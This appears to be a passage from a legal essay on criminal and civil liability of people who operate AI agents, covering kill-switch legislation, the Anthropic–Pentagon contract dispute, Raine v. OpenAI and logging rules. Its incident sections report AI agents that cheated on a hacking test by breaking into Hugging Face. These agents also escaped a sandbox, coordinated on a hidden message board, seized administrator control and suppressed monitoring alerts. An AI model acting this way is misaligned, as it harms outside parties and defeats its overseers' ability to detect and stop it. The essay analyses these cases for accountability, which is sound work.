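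Treating the manager as still having effective control seems fair, but it does not fit easily into the doctrine. Denying a defendant the defence of intoxication removes an excuse, but it does not prove effective control, which the prosecution has to establish. Criminal courts would be reluctant to pretend that the manager had a power that no longer existed. The prosecution would also need evidence of what the manager understood when removing the safeguards, and with that evidence it could often charge recklessness directly instead of relying on superior responsibility.

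A legislature could solve the first problem by holding anyone who gives up control of a dangerous system responsible for it as if they had kept control. The rule would need an exception for handing the system to someone competent to run it, since a firm that sells its agent to another business also gives up control.

### Powers the operator keeps

In most cases, the operator still has enough power to stop the agent, so the court would not have to pretend that it does. Even the manager who disabled the off switch could cancel the agent's passwords, disconnect the computer it runs on or close the firm's account with the developer. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that reporting offenders to the authorities could be enough where a commander had no disciplinary powers. By analogy, phoning the other carrier to ask it to block the agent might be enough.

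However, the power to stop the agent is useful only if someone can use it in time. Suppose the agent deletes 4,000 bookings at five a second, which takes a little over 13 minutes. With monitoring on, an alert reaches the night supervisor after two minutes, and cutting off the agent takes another three. The carrier loses 1,500 bookings in those five minutes and keeps the other 2,500. With monitoring off, the supervisor can still cut off the agent but doesn't know there is a reason to, and the carrier loses all 4,000.

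The supervisor in that example had control but lacked knowledge. Switching off the monitoring therefore makes knowledge harder to prove, but it does less to defeat proof of control than it may appear to. Leaving the monitoring on was also an obvious measure available to the manager who switched it off.

If effective control is judged by the powers an operator retains, the prosecution's case grows stronger each day the filter stays off, because the operator could have restored it and did not. This makes counting retained powers the best available test for a business that runs its own agent. The test does not work against someone who uploads a stripped model to a public website, because that person cannot recall the copies. A prosecutor would have to charge that person directly, if at all.

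### Who can stop the model

How much power an operator retains depends largely on where the model runs.

| Power | Hosted by its developer | Run by a customer on its own machines | Run on a closed government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the model | The developer, for everyone; the customer can stop its own use | The customer | The government |
| Revoke a user's access | The developer; the customer, for its own staff | The customer | The government |
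| Restore a safeguard | Whichever of them controls that safeguard | The customer | The government; the developer can supply an update if the government accepts it |
| See what the model is doing | Both, to different degrees | The customer | The government |

The developer of a hosted model can sometimes cut off all users but not a specific group. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

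On a closed network, the developer may have no power over its model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case about Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, describes Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model. Part of the system gives users' requests a risk score, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Ramasamy, a company witness, as saying that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch" and could update the model only if the government and its cloud provider agreed.

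More than one person can have effective control. If the logistics firm rents its model, both the firm and the developer could have stopped the agent. But the developer may serve millions of customers and not know that one of them has switched off a filter. In that case, the developer would meet the control element but not the knowledge element.

### A legal duty to keep a kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to keep the power to stop their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January.

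The Department of Homeland Security would write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the department could order proportionate action, including any of these steps. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn affected customers where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would verify this by audit or inspection. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions.

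These duties would produce good evidence of control. A company that complied could not plausibly claim that it had been unable to stop its model. A company that let the switch stop working would breach a specific legal duty, and a regulator could penalise it without relying on a theory of prior fault. The power to suspend a single account may matter most, because it would remove a respectable reason for hesitating. Under *Bemba*, commanders can choose the least disruptive measure they reasonably expect to work, so a developer would have such a reason if it could only cut off every customer at once.

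Evidence that a company could stop a model is not enough to show that the company was its commander. Buchan and Tsagourias, for example, would not count developers as commanders. The bill would therefore help prove one part of command responsibility, and mainly against developers, even though a customer may have removed the safeguard.

Most operators would also fall outside the bill. It covers only companies that offer their technology to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and use a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The logistics firm does not meet the first two conditions, though it may meet the third through the model it rents.

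Under the bill, one kind of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which can include a system altering its safety restrictions without permission from its developer or operator. That example does not apply if the operator makes or approves the change. The change could still lead to an incident if the system then did something its operator did not intend and killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage.

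Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. The bill gives the authority to use them to the homeland security secretary, who must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. It is vaguer about when they could be used, because it defines a loss of control as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend, which could literally describe a very minor error. The secretary's duty to respond proportionately would limit the consequences.

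Another problem is that the bill has no express exception for closed networks. Read literally, it might require a covered developer to keep a switch for a model running inside a military system, unless the department's rules exclude such systems. The Pentagon has spent much of 2026 objecting to the idea of an AI company having that kind of power.

### "Any lawful use"

Superior responsibility applies more directly to the armed forces than to a logistics firm, because the people in charge are commanders and the possible harms include war crimes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned contract terms that prohibited the armed forces from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

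According to the district court, the Pentagon began asking Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* reports that the memorandum set a six-month deadline and told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints". The memorandum also said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

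Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. Anthropic said it would prefer to keep serving the armed forces with both limits in place, and offered to help them move to another supplier if they did not want that.

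On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation that day, and the Pentagon issued formal designations in early March. Anthropic challenged them in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge noted that the Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

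The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The vote was 2–1. In October, Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

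The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable argument about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, objected to the August ruling, arguing that the armed forces face uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Commanders answer for military decisions, so there is a case for letting them make those decisions without a company's permission.

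But Anthropic had reserved only a contractual right and had no practical power to stop anyone. The district court found that Anthropic could not enforce its terms technologically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The government had first justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access, but later abandoned that claim. Removing the two limits would therefore leave the Pentagon's control unchanged, and a commander who used Claude afterward could not argue, as the logistics firm's manager could, that removing safeguards had made the system harder to control.

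### Who would answer for an unlawful strike

Suppose a US unit uses a model bought on "any lawful use" terms to choose and attack targets without further human approval, and the model mistakes a school for a command post. The prosecution would have to look at the people who ordered the strike, supplied the unit with the weapon or approved the weapon for use. The contract would not protect anyone, since it permits only lawful uses. It also would not make the company that sold the model a superior, because a company with no access to the network could not have stopped the attack.

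Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is the obvious source for what their duties were. Miller quotes the 2012 edition, which required designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition kept this requirement. Neither edition requires a person to approve every attack. The directive requires realistic testing, training for the weapon's users, and appropriate care from those who authorise or operate it. The June 2026 memorandum ordered a rewrite, which may soon change the wording.

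Breaking the directive is not in itself a war crime, but its duties could help a prosecutor name the specific measure that *Bemba* requires. If the unit skipped a required test, the commander could hardly claim that nobody had explained what a diligent officer would do. An American court-martial would probably not need to rely on superior responsibility, because US military law already punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect. Because the United States has not joined the ICC, the court could normally prosecute an American only for crimes committed on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction.

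It is harder to establish what the commander could have foreseen. Chris Jenks, a law professor, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that this is unclear with AI weapons because other people decide, before the commander receives a system, how much risk it will tolerate. The armed forces may also want some unpredictability, since it makes a weapon harder for an enemy to counter. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attack on the school, he thinks nobody should be criminally liable, just as the law accepts some honest mistakes by human pilots.

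Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, go further and say that a commander cannot meet the "should have known" standard for such systems. They would move criminal liability to the officials who reviewed and approved the weapon, if violations were objectively foreseeable. They would also have the armed forces teach commanders when a system is safe to use, so that other officers could judge whether a commander had acted reasonably.

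Miller is less worried about the commander. Like Spadaro, he thinks an autonomous weapon's failure is unforeseeable only the first time, and he would then require the commander to have it investigated. A superior who misinformed the commander about the weapon's reliability may be at fault. Miller's view seems more convincing than a blanket rule that commanders cannot foresee what AI will do. But even a first failure is foreseeable if tests or the manufacturer had already revealed the problem.

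Anthropic's refusal matters here because it put a warning on record. Amodei emailed a senior Pentagon official that the company did not consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January he proposed guardrails that he said were based on the company's understanding of its models' capabilities and failure modes. An official who later approved Claude for that use could not easily claim that a reliability failure was unforeseeable. The warning would be weaker evidence about another company's model, although Amodei's public statement also referred to today's technology in general. It would prove little about a commander in the field who had not been told about it. The January memorandum's remark about "imperfect alignment" shows that the Pentagon accepted a general risk, but not that anyone expected a particular crime.

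Shifting liability to the officials who approve weapons would raise the problem of control again. An official who approves a system in Washington may have no power over it when a unit uses it months later. To convict that official as a superior, a court would have to judge control at the time of approval, which the doctrine does not easily allow. A separate offence of approving a weapon despite foreseeable violations would be simpler and fairer, because the official would be tried for the decision they made.

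Unlike those officials, a defence secretary has authority over the armed forces both when removing a company's limits and when a unit later uses the model, so control would be comparatively easy to prove. The secretary might have had only a general warning before the first unlawful strike. After receiving a report of that strike, the secretary would know of a specific danger and still have the power to withdraw the system.

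## What the operator knew: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and could have halted the test, so effective control would be fairly easy to prove. Whether anyone at OpenAI could be liable as a superior depends mostly on what they knew. The company has since published a detailed chronology of the incident.

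### What OpenAI had switched off

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. One of the models was GPT‑5.6 Sol, a version of a product already on sale. The other, which did most of the hacking, was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

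OpenAI removed a safeguard when it switched off the classifiers, though for a good reason. A test cannot measure hacking if classifiers block it. OpenAI relied instead on a sandbox with no direct connection to the internet, where the agents fetched the software they needed through a shared internal service.

That reason does not explain why nobody was watching more closely, since a monitor that only raises an alarm does not affect a model's score. OpenAI already used a system to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had mostly not extended it to research tests. A prosecutor would therefore do better to criticise the missing monitor than the missing classifiers.

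### The warnings and the intrusion

These are the main dates in OpenAI's account:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
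| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI takes it offline and starts making fixes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, just after midnight |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
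| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to it, and Hugging Face also concluded from its own investigation that they were trying to cheat, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI says they also copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems.

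The test itself may have encouraged this. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from that unsolved group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. If OpenAI's staff knew this before July, they had some reason to expect that a very persistent model would look for another way to get the answers.

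Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own, KQED reported. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI discovered the connection to its agents on 20 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, nine days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then somebody had alerted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

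OpenAI says it made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The accounts differ in emphasis, but in both, OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the intrusion in time to stop it.

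### Did anyone know?

Superior responsibility does not currently cover hacking. If a statute extended it to computer intrusion and treated AI agents as subordinates, the prosecution would have to prove what a particular person knew, because the company's name on the report does not make any one manager guilty.

Actual knowledge is the hardest standard to meet. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew on 11 July that its agents were inside Hugging Face or about to enter it, so a charge of knowingly failing to prevent the intrusion would probably not succeed. From 20 July, OpenAI's staff did know, and their duty to repress began. Responders had begun stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI reported that the prototype and related models were shut down by 23 July, though it found one more copy running and stopped it on 29 July. It would be hard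 to call that response inadequate.

The prosecution might have more success with events in May. On 13 May, an agent used someone else's exposed login token to search Hugging Face for a file. On 26 May, agents used other exposed tokens to create material on the site. If the team that noticed forbidden internet access around that time also saw the tokens, someone at OpenAI knew of misuse of Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the main intrusion. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July incident, but a superior's duty to repress an earlier offence does not depend on its connection to a later one. The prosecution would still need evidence of what the team saw and whom it told.

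### Did anyone have reason to know?

The Yugoslavia tribunal's test, which requires that some warning was available to the superior, fits the facts better. On 27 June, responders realised that agents were leaving each other messages and using the shared service to get into the network. On 5 July, they found unauthorised administrator-level control of that service. The tribunal's example of a warning was soldiers who drank before a mission, and agents that had taken over one of their owner's servers seem at least as alarming.

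The defence would answer that both warnings concerned OpenAI's own network, and that an agent that interferes with the computers around it will not necessarily attack outsiders. The prosecution could point to the forbidden internet access in May, which showed that agents could get out of the network. That argument works only against someone who knew about both problems. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. However, the responders on 27 June had found the board.

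If the responders wrote down what they found and the leaders could have opened the file, a court might treat the leaders as knowing its contents even if they never read it. OpenAI also had records of the agents' reasoning, and when it reviewed millions of runs after the incident, it found that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during the prototype's training. Treating these records as an unread report would be a stretch, because nobody can read millions of transcripts without software to search them, whereas a commander can read a doctor's report in a few minutes. The records are closer to what an inspection would have found, which does not count under this test.

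It is also unclear whether the on-call staff who gave advice on 27 June could have stopped the run themselves. OpenAI has since given responders the option of ending experiments and plans to clarify who may pause them, which suggests that it was unclear in June who had authority. A responder may therefore have been warned but lacked effective control, while a leader who had control was not warned. If so, neither would be guilty. But the responder could still have reported the problem to someone with more authority, and a court might treat that power as enough control.

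Prosecuting the company might avoid this difficulty. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what a bank's employees separately knew. Later courts have been wary of using this approach to prove intent, but it would suit a case in which one team saw the agents reach the internet and another saw them take over a server.

### Should they have known?

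This standard also covers what a person would have discovered by doing their duty, and the best evidence of what OpenAI would have discovered is in its own report. The company says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early experiments, the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Using the instructions and software set-up from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

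A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. A complaint described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, says that about 1,200 agents used the hidden channel and about 700 of them joined the attack, or 58%. If the product set-up had cut each agent's chance of joining to 0.58%, about seven would still have joined on average. If they had acted independently, the chance that none would have joined is

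(1 − 0.0058)^1200 ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

The agents shared techniques, so a few attackers might have achieved much less than 700 did. But if a court required proof of causation, the monitor would be the better safeguard for the prosecution to cite, because one alert could have led someone to stop the whole run.

OpenAI's best defence is that such criticism relies on hindsight, which the *Bemba* appeal judges warned against. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. But the monitoring was not new, because OpenAI was already using something similar on its coding agents. The company also concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who let testing resume on 7 July without better monitoring probably should have known that the agents might get out again. It is less certain that they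 should have known the agents would attack another company.

A civil jury might not hear all of this evidence. California's rules generally prevent a claimant from proving negligence with evidence of safety improvements made after an accident, because allowing it might discourage companies from making them. But they would not prevent a claimant from proving what monitoring OpenAI already used in June.

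### Did they consciously disregard the danger?

To meet Article 28's test for civilians, OpenAI's managers must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated a crime. The decision of 27 June comes closest, because people investigated a real warning, learned that agents were misusing the network and advised letting them continue. But the warning was about activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and it is doubtful that it *clearly* indicated an attack on anyone else.

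The restart on 7 July is also hard to describe as conscious disregard. OpenAI had taken the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the known gaps and reported a flaw to the software's maker. The agents got out again within about a day, which suggests that the fixes were inadequate but doesn't show that anyone expected them to be.

Internal messages could change this assessment. The case would be considerably stronger if an engineer had written that nobody had tested the fixes or that a release schedule required the tests to restart, or if there were proof that whoever approved the restart had heard about the internet access in May. But the on-call staff may have had a sound reason for their advice on 27 June, such as an assurance that the sandbox had no way out. None of this evidence is public. Without it, the charge of conscious disregard would probably fail,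 and whether the operator "had reason to know" would depend on who received the earlier warnings.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of the agents' escape, which leaves open whether OpenAI noticed them. Ignoring a sign requires noticing it, so it involves a different degree of fault from missing one. The state can sue without choosing between the two, but a prosecutor relying on the civilian test would have to prove that OpenAI ignored the signs.

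### The nonprofit's suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit based in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice that breaks another law. Here, that law is the state's anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. CNBC reported that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm its rogue systems caused.

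Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST points to the decisions to disable the cyber safeguards and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

On the public evidence, both accusations would be difficult to prove against a particular employee. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. California's courts need not apply that federal test to the state's statute, but if they did, OpenAI could say that its responders had investigated each alert.

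Alternatively, LASST relies on what the agents themselves "knew". An agent that uses somebody else's login has information showing that it lacks permission, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as knowledge and, if so, whether to attribute it to OpenAI. LASST also cites Assembly Bill 316, which stops OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy but does not turn an agent's information into an employee's knowledge.

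Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show its own loss. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court accepted that such spending can be enough if an organisation was pursuing an existing mission and did not spend the money on the lawsuit.

LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from unfair business practices and from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. The word "knowingly" could weaken the second part. If it refers only to what employees know, OpenAI might have complied with such an order throughout the July intrusion. An order to monitor tests, or to keep them disconnected, would be easier to enforce.

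OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November, naming both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how carefully it controlled such tests. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

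The state has two legal grounds. The first is again the Unfair Competition Law, but Bonta does not need to show that his office lost money, and he generally does not need to prove that OpenAI intended to break the law or deceive anyone. The second is public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. In the state's lead paint case, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court required proof that the manufacturers actually knew of the hazard. If the same requirement applies here, the hazard would presumably be that dangerous agents could escape from tests. By 5 July, OpenAI had much better notice of that hazard than of an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

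Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance, repayment of money wrongly obtained, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The penalties could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000. If it instead counted every Californian who received a misleading assurance, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The court orders might affect OpenAI more than either penalty, because a judge could specify which safeguards must run during a test.

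*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. California disputes the claim of cooperation in its complaint, which says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

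Boone also notes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it uses internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure affects what OpenAI can say about later incidents, because everyone at the company has since been warned not to treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

In late November, Bonta wrote in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That is a more serious accusation than failing to notice them. The allegations in both suits remain unproven.

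Other states are also investigating. In August, a group of 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena later that month (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). These steps could eventually produce the internal messages needed to meet the harder knowledge standards.

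By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's prototype, which was never meant for release, than for GPT‑5.6, which was already on sale.

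### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems, but this followed a mistake rather than a decision to remove a safeguard. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents that the company had disclosed since 30 July. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

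If Anthropic's staff believed the tests were isolated, they did not know that real companies were at risk. They had reason to know if a warning had reached them, such as an alert about outside traffic. Without one, the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard would probably protect them, even if a simple check of the connection would have revealed the mistake. The "should have known" standard might not, because whoever runs a hacking test has an obvious duty to check that it is disconnected. Conscious disregard would be very hard to prove against someone who had simply misunderstood the set-up.

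The mistake also affects the underlying crime. If an employer tells a human security tester that a real company is a mock-up, and the tester attacks it, the tester ordinarily lacks a guilty mind, at least until something reveals the truth. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it judged their behavior reckless and misaligned. If a statute let a court attribute recklessness to software, that finding could help establish the agents' offence, but it would not be evidence of what their supervisors knew.

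OpenAI's position is worse than Anthropic's because it switched off the classifiers on purpose and resumed testing after finding that its systems had been compromised. Anthropic would lose much of this advantage if investigators found that someone had noticed the connection and let the tests continue. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July also gave all developers good reason to check their own tests, so they had less excuse after that date.

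### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that before his death the company weakened its safeguards by instructing the model to continue conversations about self-harm supportively, when earlier rules had required it to refuse them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that he bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help.

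Both sides therefore say someone weakened a safeguard, but they disagree about who. If OpenAI relaxed the rule, its decision applied to every user, and the family has to show what the company knew about the risk to vulnerable people. If Raine evaded a safeguard that was still working, OpenAI can argue that his own act was an intervening cause. That argument is weaker if the safeguard existed to protect people in his situation and the company could foresee that some would try to get round it.

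The Raine case also involves warnings that may never have reached a person. The parents' complaint says OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI responders investigated the alert of 27 June and made a decision about it, but it is not publicly known whether anyone did the same for Raine's messages. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, the flags might count as information available to whoever supervised the system. Under a "should have known" standard, the family could argue that a company that detects danger this reliably must arrange for someone to respond. Conscious disregard would require proof that a particular person knew such flags were going unanswered and accepted the risk.

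California civil law can raise almost the same question. To obtain punitive damages without proving fraud or intent to injure, a claimant normally has to show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in that conduct, authorised it or approved it afterwards, or must have knowingly kept on an unfit employee. Ordinary damages require much less. Florida's attorney general, whose separate suit cites Raine's death, has pleaded negligence and strict liability among other claims, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A company could therefore owe ordinary damages for failing to act on its own warnings but avoid punitive damages because no senior person saw those warnings.

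## Which records the law requires, and who can obtain them

The company's own records are usually the only way for an injured person to find out who switched off a safeguard, who agreed to it, and whether a senior manager saw a warning. Several laws already require logs for explaining accidents or monitoring products, but few of those logs would show that somebody had removed a safeguard.

### The minimum record

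To prove superior responsibility, a prosecutor must show control, knowledge and a failure to act. A negligence claim requires many of the same facts, because it also depends on what the defendant could foresee and prevent. An operator should therefore record five things.

| What to record | Use in proving control | Use in proving knowledge | Use in proving failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards were active at each moment | What the operator could still have used or restored | Whether anyone who checked the settings would have seen that a safeguard was off | A specific measure that was available, as *Bemba* requires |
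| Who changed each safeguard, and when | Who had the power to change it back | That this person knew it was off | How long they left it off |
| Who approved the change, and why | Who could have refused | What the approver had heard about the danger | Whether anyone put something in its place |
| Which warnings arrived, and who opened them | Whether the warning reached someone with authority | Whether a particular person saw the information or merely had access to it | When the duty to act began |
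| What the system then did | Whether it obeyed commands to stop | Earlier attempts that should have caused concern | Whether the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm |

Suppose the logistics firm's records show that the engineer's account switched off the filter at 2.10 p.m., eight minutes after a message from the manager. They also show that a report on the three blocked deletions had been in the manager's inbox, unopened, for six days, and that the agent's first successful deletion was at 1.40 a.m. The carrier could use these entries to prove carelessness, and a prosecutor would see that recklessness would be hard to prove against the manager. If the firm had kept only the agent's output, the carrier and the prosecutor would know little beyond the fact of the deletion.

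A log entry showing that an account opened a report doesn't prove that a particular person read it, because several people may share the account and someone can open a report without reading it. Tracking which alerts employees open is also intrusive, and European data-protection law restricts it. A firm could instead ask a named person to acknowledge serious alerts. Cost is a weaker objection, because a firm that changes ten safeguard settings a day makes only 3,650 entries a year, while a busy agent may take millions of actions.

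### Logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

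The European Union postponed these duties along with other high-risk rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose.

The reference to substantial modifications comes closest of anything in these laws to requiring a record when a safeguard is removed. If the retailer in the earlier example switched off the recruiter's confirmation step and the system logged nothing, the system would arguably breach Article 12. But the Act does not say which settings to log or require the name of whoever changed them. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Logs from these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Legislators could fairly easily extend that last requirement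 to people who change safeguards.

The six-month minimum retention period is also short, because a claimant under the Product Liability Directive generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If a deployer deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows, a victim who learned all this on the day of the accident could have no logs to use for the last 30 months of that period. The Act gives regulators access to a provider's logs on request, but gives injured people no such right. None of these duties applies to the logistics firm, because its agent is not a high-risk system.

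### Recorders in automated vehicles

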